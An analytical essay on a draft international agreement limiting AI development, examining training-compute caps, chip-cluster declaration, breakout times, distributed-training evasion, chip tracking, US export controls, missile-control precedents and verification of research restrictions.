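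### The arithmetic of 16 chips

The time a training run takes is its size in FLOP divided by the speed of the chips. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and would keep the chips busy half the time, which halves it again. Sixteen chips then deliver 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that speed, the draft's cap on new models takes

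10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 730 days.

The same division gives the times for the draft's lower limits, 10²³ FLOP for post-training and 10²² FLOP for runs that need permission, and for clusters of other sizes:

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
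| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |

For new models, the cluster rule prevents much of what the cap is meant to prevent. Sixteen chips would probably need more than two years to reach the cap, since Scher and colleagues call the assumptions behind that estimate optimistic.

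The rule does much less to enforce the lower limits. An owner of 16 undeclared chips could reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP five times a year, or carry out a run of 10²² FLOP every week. For 10²³ FLOP to take two years as well, the rule would have to cover anything above 1.6 H100s, which is hardly realistic. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to fall to eight chips, so that reaching the post-training limit would take 146 days, but they already expect a threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce.

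Other proposals also pair a cap on training compute with a limit on speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, lists a ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP in both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. *A Narrow Path* would also forbid computing faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher.

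At its maximum legal speed, a cluster would need 3.2 years to reach the cap in *A Narrow Path* and 116 days to reach Aguirre's. *A Narrow Path* sets a cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but it gives slightly more protection against a slow, hidden run than MIRI's two years, because that protection depends on the ratio of the cap to the permitted speed. The higher cap would still allow far more capable models.

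### How fast could a state break out?

Merely exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP would gain a state little, because anyone can download models that took more. Breakout time is better measured to a capability that the agreement would deny it. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, can serve as an example of a large run:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 days |
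| 100,000 | 59 days |
| 10,000 | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 16 years |
| 16 | 1,000 years |

These times assume that the state has its data and training code ready and can keep all the chips working on one model. Better methods would shorten all these times.

Under a training-run cap alone, a state with a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could at any time train a model of this size within about two months. Declaring the cluster gives other states warning and a known location to act against if warnings and sanctions fail, but it doesn't lengthen that time. According to Scher and colleagues, gathering chips in a few declared places also deters cheating, because a state that expects others to disable its data centers has less reason to cheat.

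The draft's withdrawal terms are meant to keep a state from leaving with its chips. A state must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must put its declared clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. A state that complies leaves with almost nothing to train on, but one that gives notice and then expels the inspectors could finish the run in the example ten months before the notice expires. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions did not stop its weapons program.

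The paper describes stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their approval. States could also keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. Each of these would make suddenly leaving the agreement far less useful, but a government would have to let a rival switch off part of its economy.

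Destroying AI chips and the factories that make them would give the longest breakout time. Scher and colleagues think a state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against destruction because they expect monitoring to work and don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing every AI chip.

### Training spread over many small sites

An owner could try to evade the cluster rule by dividing the work among many sites, each too small to declare. The draft has forbidden this from the start, because it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove that it was part of a larger cluster.

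MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of evasion. The simulation extrapolates results from published experiments to larger scales that nobody has tried. MIRI concluded from these projections that the original rule, which counted only computing speed, left a loophole.

The rule now also counts accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips that holds a model while the chips work on it. An H100 has 80 GB, so 16 of them have 1,280 GB, and a cluster with more than that must be declared even if it is slower than 16 H100s. Some chips have more memory for their speed than others, so a limit on speed alone would let a small site work on larger models than intended. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of evasion and means an evader would need five times as many sites.

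Cost alone would still not stop a determined government. Rahman (2026) estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that training across small sites costs roughly three times as much as training in one place, and does not consider this a substantial barrier. The extra sites are a bigger obstacle than the cost because each one needs chips that nobody has accounted for and technicians who keep quiet. MIRI concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. It bases this on a judgment about informers, inspections and chip records, which the simulation did not test. The conclusion may be more reliable for a company than for a state that can threaten its technicians with prison.

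### Chips already sold and chips still to be made

Both the cluster rule and a ceiling require knowing where the chips are. This looks feasible for new chips, because almost all of them depend on a handful of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and states could halt production if inspectors lost track of the chips.

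Taiwan and China complicate this. Taiwan probably could not sign as a state, but it already lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China is building its own chip supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

Chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it, and Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it had looked only for large facilities.

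Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the missing chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real limit is surely much lower, since a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt.

How well a search works depends mostly on the size of the facility. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks much like a hospital or a hotel from above, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection works fairly well down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and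 gets worse quickly below that. They cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state deliberately hides its chips.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters. But even clusters far below that size matter. A thousand hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, which is 30 times MIRI's cap on new models and more than the estimated total for Cursor's Composer 2, including its base model. A state with such a cluster could not train a model on the scale of Grok 4 quickly enough to be useful, but it could do a lot of forbidden post-training on a downloaded model.

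For small clusters, investigators would have to rely on paperwork and people. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report their clusters and checking the reports against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Governments could buy up small stocks, including broken chips, which would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Each state would keep a register of its declared chips, with serial numbers where possible, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

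The work would start with the largest clusters:

| Deadline in the draft's appendix | Clusters located and under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Above 100 |
| Year 2 | Above 16 |

This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips. The appendix is probably more realistic. If so, an owner of 100 undeclared chips who went unnoticed until the second year would have time to exceed the 10²⁴ cap several times over.

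Tracking new chips would gradually make up for an incomplete search for old ones, because AI chips typically last only a few years and a hidden cluster could not get replacements. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that states would need to hunt for hidden stocks only when the agreement began, provided that no new chips escaped tracking afterwards. This advantage would disappear if the computing needed for a dangerous model fell faster than the hidden chips wore out.

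### What a ceiling would take away

The main objection to limiting how many chips a country holds is that the chips used for training also run the models that everyone may keep. A model earns money only when customers use it, for example to write software, translate documents or answer questions. A ceiling on chips reduces how much of this work, called inference, a country can do, while a cap on training runs does not.

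Based on the breakout figures, an effective ceiling would have to be severe. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to take a full year, a state could own no more than about 16,000 H100-equivalents, less than 0.1% of the world's frontier chips. A ceiling of a million would leave far more chips for the economy, but the state could then complete the run in six days. For a country with a large AI industry, no ceiling would both preserve most of the benefit of the chips and delay a breakout for long.

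Scher and colleagues avoid this choice by letting states keep their chips under supervision. They compare it to the nuclear safeguards system, in which a country without nuclear weapons may have reactors and fuel if inspectors can confirm that their use is peaceful. But owners must switch off any chips that inspectors can't check, so if monitoring failed, the cluster rule would become the strictest possible holdings limit.

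A ceiling on chips has two advantages over a cap on training runs. Inspectors can count chips without learning anything about what the chips are used for, which matters to companies with trade secrets. A ceiling also limits how heavily a state can use existing models, so the case for it grows stronger if those models become dangerous to run. But as long as the worry is mainly about models that don't exist yet, a cap backed by declared clusters requires states to give up far less.

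Some states would also give up more than others. A country that owns 1,000 H100-equivalents and runs only downloaded models would lose nothing at first under a ceiling of 16,000, but the ceiling would limit how far it could expand its use of AI. A cap on training runs would hardly affect it, because it would need 16 years for the large run anyway.

### Evidence from American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, without an agreement. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration declined to enforce it four months later.

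The controls on sales left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

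According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a supplier to have a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

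BIS counts linked data centers together, much as MIRI's cluster rule counts networked chips. But the BIS threshold is 47 times MIRI's, and it applies to each data center or linked group rather than to a company's total rentals worldwide. A customer using just under 758 H100s for a year could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimated total for Composer 2. The rule would stop a company from renting a frontier-scale cluster but would still allow substantial post-training.

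The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot who say the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

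If Moonshot were the only important publisher of open-weight models, doubling the time between its releases would raise the average age of the newest public model from three months to six. Releases from other publishers would probably make the increase smaller, but three months is nearly as long as the published lag between open and closed models in general capability.

So far this is a forecast from unnamed sources. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licenses, so the full effect will take time to appear. Chips are also only one cause of the delays. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation had already delayed GLM-5.5.

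The older controls slowed Chinese developers less than the number of chips they could legally buy would suggest. In July 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described Kimi K3 as approaching the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. Moonshot may have had more computing power than its rivals assumed. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The November rule also introduced license requirements for chips going to Thailand and four other countries, citing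 the risk of diversion.

Smuggling and rented chips would also be problems for a limit on chip holdings, which would have to count the chips a state uses abroad as well as those on its territory. But an agreement would give inspectors declarations from the Chinese government, access to its data centers and a register to check sales against, all of which American officials lack. An agreed limit would therefore probably be evaded less than the export controls are, as long as the governments that signed it wanted it to work.

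American controls restrict chips but not training runs, so Chinese developers can use every chip they have for training, and they have a strong reason to develop methods that need fewer. On 23 November, four days after the new rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. A ceiling on chips would give every state that signed it the same incentive, unless the agreement also restricted research into such methods.

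## What do missile export rules show about drawing a numerical line?

A training-run cap and a limit on chips both use a number to stand in for a danger that nobody can measure directly. Missile export rules have used a number this way since 1987, when the G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its 35 members try not to export missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

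*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the payload and range limits to a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983. The group wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. To set the range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread, and judged that military planners there would have little interest in missiles with a range under about 300 km.

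### What the exporters agreed to

Under the MTCR guidelines, Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers their main subsystems, such as rocket stages. Governments should apply "a strong presumption to deny" these exports, whatever the buyer wants them for, and approve them only rarely. They should never export factories for making Category I items.

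Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many of which have civilian uses, and complete systems that can fly at least 300 km with a lighter payload. Governments decide case by case whether to allow these exports.

At first the partners were concerned only with nuclear weapons. In 1992 they widened the aim to include chemical and biological weapons, and the guidelines of January 1993, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces, reflect the change. A chemical or biological payload can weigh far less than 500 kg, so a missile below the weight limit could still deliver one. The partners kept the limit and added a test of the buyer's intent. If a government judges that a buyer means to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies to a missile of any size.

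The two numbers also depend on each other, because a missile with a lighter load flies farther. A missile that carries 800 kg for 280 km might carry 500 kg well past 300 km, which would put it over the line. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the list of controlled items, therefore tells governments to take this trade-off into account. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks and the best trajectory, ignoring any operational restrictions.

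China, which is not a partner, accepted the same principle in 1994. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) calls it "inherent capability", meaning that a missile counts if it can deliver 500 kg over a distance of 300 km, whatever its maker advertises. The two countries had been arguing about exports to Pakistan related to China's M-11 missile. CSIS's *DF-11* gives this type a range of 280 to 300 km and a payload of 500 to 800 kg, so whether it fell under the rule depended on how it was measured.

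The MTCR is an arrangement among suppliers, and its guidelines do not call for buyers to go without missiles or for partners to give up their own. The MTCR website describes it as an informal political understanding with no legally binding obligations or provisions for verification. Each government decides on its own exports, and partners only promise to consult one another before selling something that another partner has refused to sell. Since 1993, however, the United States has accepted new members without nuclear weapons only if they give up missiles above the line, according to Wagner (2001), in *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership*. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, so applicants have to meet this condition.

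The regime therefore resembles American controls on chip exports more than it resembles the MIRI draft, in which states would restrict themselves.

### How the line held up

Manufacturers designed missiles to fit just under the export limit. Rosoboronexport's *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a page from Russia's state arms exporter, gives the export model a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* lists Russia's own version at 400 to 500 km and up to 700 kg. The two weigh about the same at launch, so the export model may be able to do more than advertised.

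BrahMos, a cruise missile that India and Russia developed together, had a range of 290 km, just under the 300 km line in the Missile Technology Control Regime, because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. India joined in 2016, and the two countries soon agreed to extend the range beyond 600 km. The Hindu's *Range of BrahMos to be doubled* quotes sources saying this would take only "slight re-engineering". Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With ‘Enhanced Range’ of 900 km* reports that the changes included new software and smaller parts in the propulsion system, and that India can upgrade its older missiles too. Because such small changes were enough, it is hard to say how far below the line the original design really was.

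A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and the United States launches some government satellites on converted Peacekeeper nuclear missiles. The Annex therefore lists space rockets alongside ballistic missiles. The guidelines state that they are not meant to impede space programs that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but that condition is hard for a large rocket to meet.

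Drones fitted worst. A reconnaissance drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km is in Category I, like a cruise missile, even if it is slow and nobody intends to load it with a warhead. Manned aircraft are exempt, although the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted that every country then suspected of seeking weapons of mass destruction already had planes it could adapt to deliver them. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes American proposals, beginning in 2017, to relax the shared rules for some drones. Changing those rules takes consensus. From 2020 the United States instead changed how it applied them itself:

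| Date | Change in American practice |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Selected drones slower than 800 km/h count as Category II |
| January 2025 | Officials have more discretion to approve any Category I export to certain partners, though the presumption of denial remains |
| September 2025 | Officials review drone exports much as they review exports of manned fighter aircraft |

The last change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones, according to a Reuters report cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The numbers in the Annex never changed. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them later for missiles with conventional warheads.

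### Did it slow the spread of missiles?

The evidence that the regime works is mostly expert judgment. The Congressional Research Service describes its standards as widely regarded as effective. Even CSIS, which wants the United States to drop its presumption against missile sales to close allies, credits the regime with raising the costs of missile programs, slowing them, and helping to end some, in countries from Iraq to Brazil. Neither source separates the regime's effect from that of other events in those countries, such as the 1991 war in Iraq.

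CSIS attributes the controls' early success to the technological superiority of the United States and its allies. Determined buyers eventually found other ways to get missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India Missile Overview* says that decades outside the regime led India to build a missile industry that export controls can now hardly disrupt. CSIS argues that American restraint in exporting drones similarly led Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own, and left a market for China, which attaches fewer conditions to its sales. Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply missiles to Russia.

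The line was also useful to a state outside the regime. In 2000, China pledged not to help other states develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, the pledge defined these missiles by the same 500 kg and 300 km thresholds but did not mention the MTCR. The numbers let China make a definite promise without joining. The test of intention was harder to adopt from outside, or at least harder to check. The Congressional Research Service (2002) found it unclear whether China had followed the wider 1993 guidelines.

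### South Korea's limits on itself

For a promise like the one in the MIRI draft, South Korea is a better precedent than the regime, because it limited its own missiles. In 1979 it agreed with the United States to keep its ballistic missiles within 180 km and 500 kg. Kim (2021), in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea*, reports that Washington provided missile technology in return, because it wanted to keep Seoul from building a nuclear force. The text is still classified, but the main terms are known:

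| Year | Range limit | Payload limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea accepts limits and receives American technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | It joins the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship and shelled an island in 2010 |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea's missiles were improving quickly |
| 2020 | 800 km | None | The United States drops its limits on solid fuel in South Korean space rockets |
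| 2021 | None | None | The two countries end the guidelines |

The first limit lasted 22 years, and the later ones lasted 11, five, three and one. North Korea had promised nothing comparable. It had not yet tested its first Scud missile when the guidelines began, and each improvement in North Korea's arsenal gave Seoul a stronger case for relaxing the guidelines.

Lifting the 500 kg payload limit in 2017 also weakened the 800 km range limit, although the two governments did not change it. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) describes the Hyunmoo-4, a South Korean missile that flies 800 km with a payload reported at 2,000 kg. With half that payload, it would fly more than 1,000 km. While the payload limit applied, South Korea had no reason to build a booster that powerful. Afterwards, it could have a missile that stayed within the range limit with a heavy warhead but would exceed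 it with a lighter one.

The guidelines limited South Korea's missiles for decades. It is doubtful that they also kept it from building nuclear weapons, since its nuclear weapons program had already ended in the mid-1970s, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

### Testing a FLOP threshold the same way

The history of the missile line suggests five things to ask of any number that stands in for a danger. The table applies them to MIRI's cap on new models:

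| Question | 500 kg and 300 km | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Can others measure it? | Yes, from the design and from flight tests | Yes, if inspectors watch the chips during training |
| Does it separate the dangerous from the harmless? | Well for Scud-type missiles, badly for drones and space rockets | Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model takes |
| Does it count substitutes? | It counts range against payload but ignores manned aircraft | It leaves inference free |
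| Is it slow to cross from just below? | Not for BrahMos | No, a developer can resume a run from saved weights |
| Does it keep its meaning over time? | The physics stays the same | No, the same FLOP buys more capability each year |

The first row is the strongest argument for a FLOP cap, because engineers can calculate a missile's range, while officials can dispute a buyer's intentions indefinitely. Similarly, rival governments that could never agree on whether a planned model was dangerous might agree on how many operations its training would take. MIRI's middle band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, works somewhat like Category II, since inspectors would judge each run on its merits. But a missile exporter decides alone, whereas under the MIRI draft either an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse a run.

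If states adopted the cap, developers would probably train many models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just as Russia sells a missile with a range of 280 km. These models would be legal, and still less capable than models trained far above the cap. But a developer with 1,000 H100s could resume the run and add another 10²⁴ FLOP in only 12 days. The cap therefore has to be set well below the level that worries the signatories, so that a small violation stays harmless. The missile working group left little such margin, though it did choose a payload near the bottom of Livermore's range.

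South Korea's experience after 2017 shows the risk of limiting one quantity when another can substitute for it. Since inference can partly replace training, a cap on training that leaves inference unrestricted resembles a range limit without a payload limit. States could borrow the rule of inherent capability and judge a model by the best it could do with heavy inference, regardless of how its owner normally runs it. But while an engineer can calculate how much farther a missile will fly with half its load, the trade-off between inference and training can only be estimated much more roughly, so two governments could in good faith reach different answers about the same model.

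Missile controls also apply to physical goods, and a government can stop each shipment. Even a complete set of blueprints leaves the buyer with years of manufacturing to do, whereas published weights are the finished product. The MTCR Annex exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which it defines as anything available without restrictions on further distribution. States that copied this exemption into an AI agreement would leave most open-weight models outside the controls. They could still apply the missile regime's approach to AI chips.

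The missile line and a FLOP cap also become outdated in different ways. A rocket that could carry 500 kg for 300 km in 1987 can do the same today, but the line now fits the danger less well, because precise guidance has made missiles with ordinary explosives far more useful and drones have spread. The United States came to see the old numbers as too strict, whereas a fixed FLOP cap would become too loose.

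The United States could not change the shared missile rules without the other partners' consent, so the numerical limits stayed the same even as American practice changed. If the United States or China vetoed a lower cap under the MIRI draft, the models permitted under the existing cap would keep improving.

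## Can states promise not to look for better training methods?

A fixed cap allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better data. MIRI assumes a threefold annual rate, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

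The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. Any government could promise this, but it is less clear whether a rival could believe it, because research leaves much less physical evidence than a large data center does.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Newer estimates of the pace are mostly higher, and none is precise. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put it at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates ran from twofold to 400-fold, and its authors consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computing any model had used to reach each score on a common index, and found a weighted average of 60-fold a year.

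The table shows what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth if research continued, measured by the training that the same result would have taken when the agreement began:

| Years after the start | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |

At the historical rate, the cap would be 240 times looser after five years. At Epoch's rate, a legal run would be worth twice the speculative figure for Grok 4 after three years.

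The rule on undeclared clusters loosens at the same speed. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach the cap. If methods improved threefold a year, then about two and a half years into the agreement a single H100 could do equally useful training in two years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

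Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of progress at the historical rate, and negotiators who lowered the cap once a year would have had no warning of it.

The highest estimates are open to doubt. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual rate would make the newer design about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Epoch attributes much of the gain to better data, including data generated by other models. In an early case of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computing. Under a halt, this kind of progress would reduce the computing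 needed to reproduce today's best capabilities, but it would do less to produce new ones.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small language models trained with older and newer techniques. Most techniques reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two each, and by less than a factor of ten together. On a logarithmic scale, two changes accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct: the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both improve efficiency more in larger runs. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one.

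If that pattern holds, a cap on training would itself slow the progress that undermines it. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. Other evidence suggests that a cap might not slow progress much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where developers reproduce known capabilities in smaller and cheaper models, and a cap would confine everyone to that kind of work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives an example: DeepSeek-V3 matched or outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with about an eleventh of the chip-hours, on weaker chips. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, the bottom of Epoch's range, the cap would in effect be 32 times looser after five years.

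### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it takes
- methods for spreading training over many sites, or for staying under the thresholds on purpose
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
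- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The article also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning. Research on specific applications is exempt only as long as it does not advance general abilities. A Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which no member could fund, host, teach or publish. Scher and colleagues want to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

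The list of techniques approved for runs that need permission helps enforce the research ban, because inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method in the code as evidence of forbidden research. A state could still make a discovery in secret, but it could not openly use it in a large declared data center.

The text leaves a lot to the officials who would interpret it. A technique that makes training 5% cheaper hardly reduces costs "dramatically", but if the savings from twenty such techniques combined fully, they would cut the cost by 64%, about as much as a year of progress at the historical rate. The line between general and specific research is also unclear. A hospital team that trains a model to read scans might find a method that improves any model. Under Article IX, the team would report the discovery to a national agency, which would contain the discovery and pass the report on to the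 international division.

### How little equipment a discovery needs

A cap on computing would still allow much of the research into better training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing behind the experiments in each original paper. Either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2 (roughly 10²¹ FLOP) would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computing, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors didn't need to train a model to prove that they worked.

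Anyone could keep 16 H100s undeclared, which is twice Barnett's limit. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, those chips could repeat all the experiments in the original Transformer paper in about 42 minutes.

Barnett's figures omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so a discovery takes more computing in total than they show. The computing used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, the median in 2028 would be about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. But researchers with few chips would probably learn to use them more carefully, and might look for methods that suit small models.

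The findings of Gundlach and colleagues also apply here. If the most useful ideas prove valuable only in large training runs, a secret team with 16 chips could invent one and not recognize its value. To test it, the team would often need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help states check compliance with a research ban and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. It covers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, well-known companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups acting on their own.

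| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, screening of the work that AI models do |
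| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the creation or spread of AI that can do AI research, protecting existing methods |

Five of the 28 are not strictly checks. For example, leaders could publicly order their officials to report secret projects, which would make such projects riskier to run without revealing any.

Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to expose covert projects. A whistleblower program could follow that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone informing on a government would need more than money, so Scher suggests asylum for the informant's whole family. Inspectors could also search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such inspections, which the inspected state cannot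 refuse, but no member has ever done so.

Declared companies are easier to check. AI software could read all their code and experiment records and report only whether it had found a new training method, which would keep trade secrets private. Inspectors would have to be sure that the software saw all the code and that nobody could fool it. Human auditors could also work at the company full time, as US inspectors have done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions would cost almost nothing, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent adversary.

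All this is more practical because few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In 2025, David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting with the computing power for a frontier model. Governments would notice if many of these people stopped publishing and moved to the same town. But the wider pool includes about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and many millions who know the basics.

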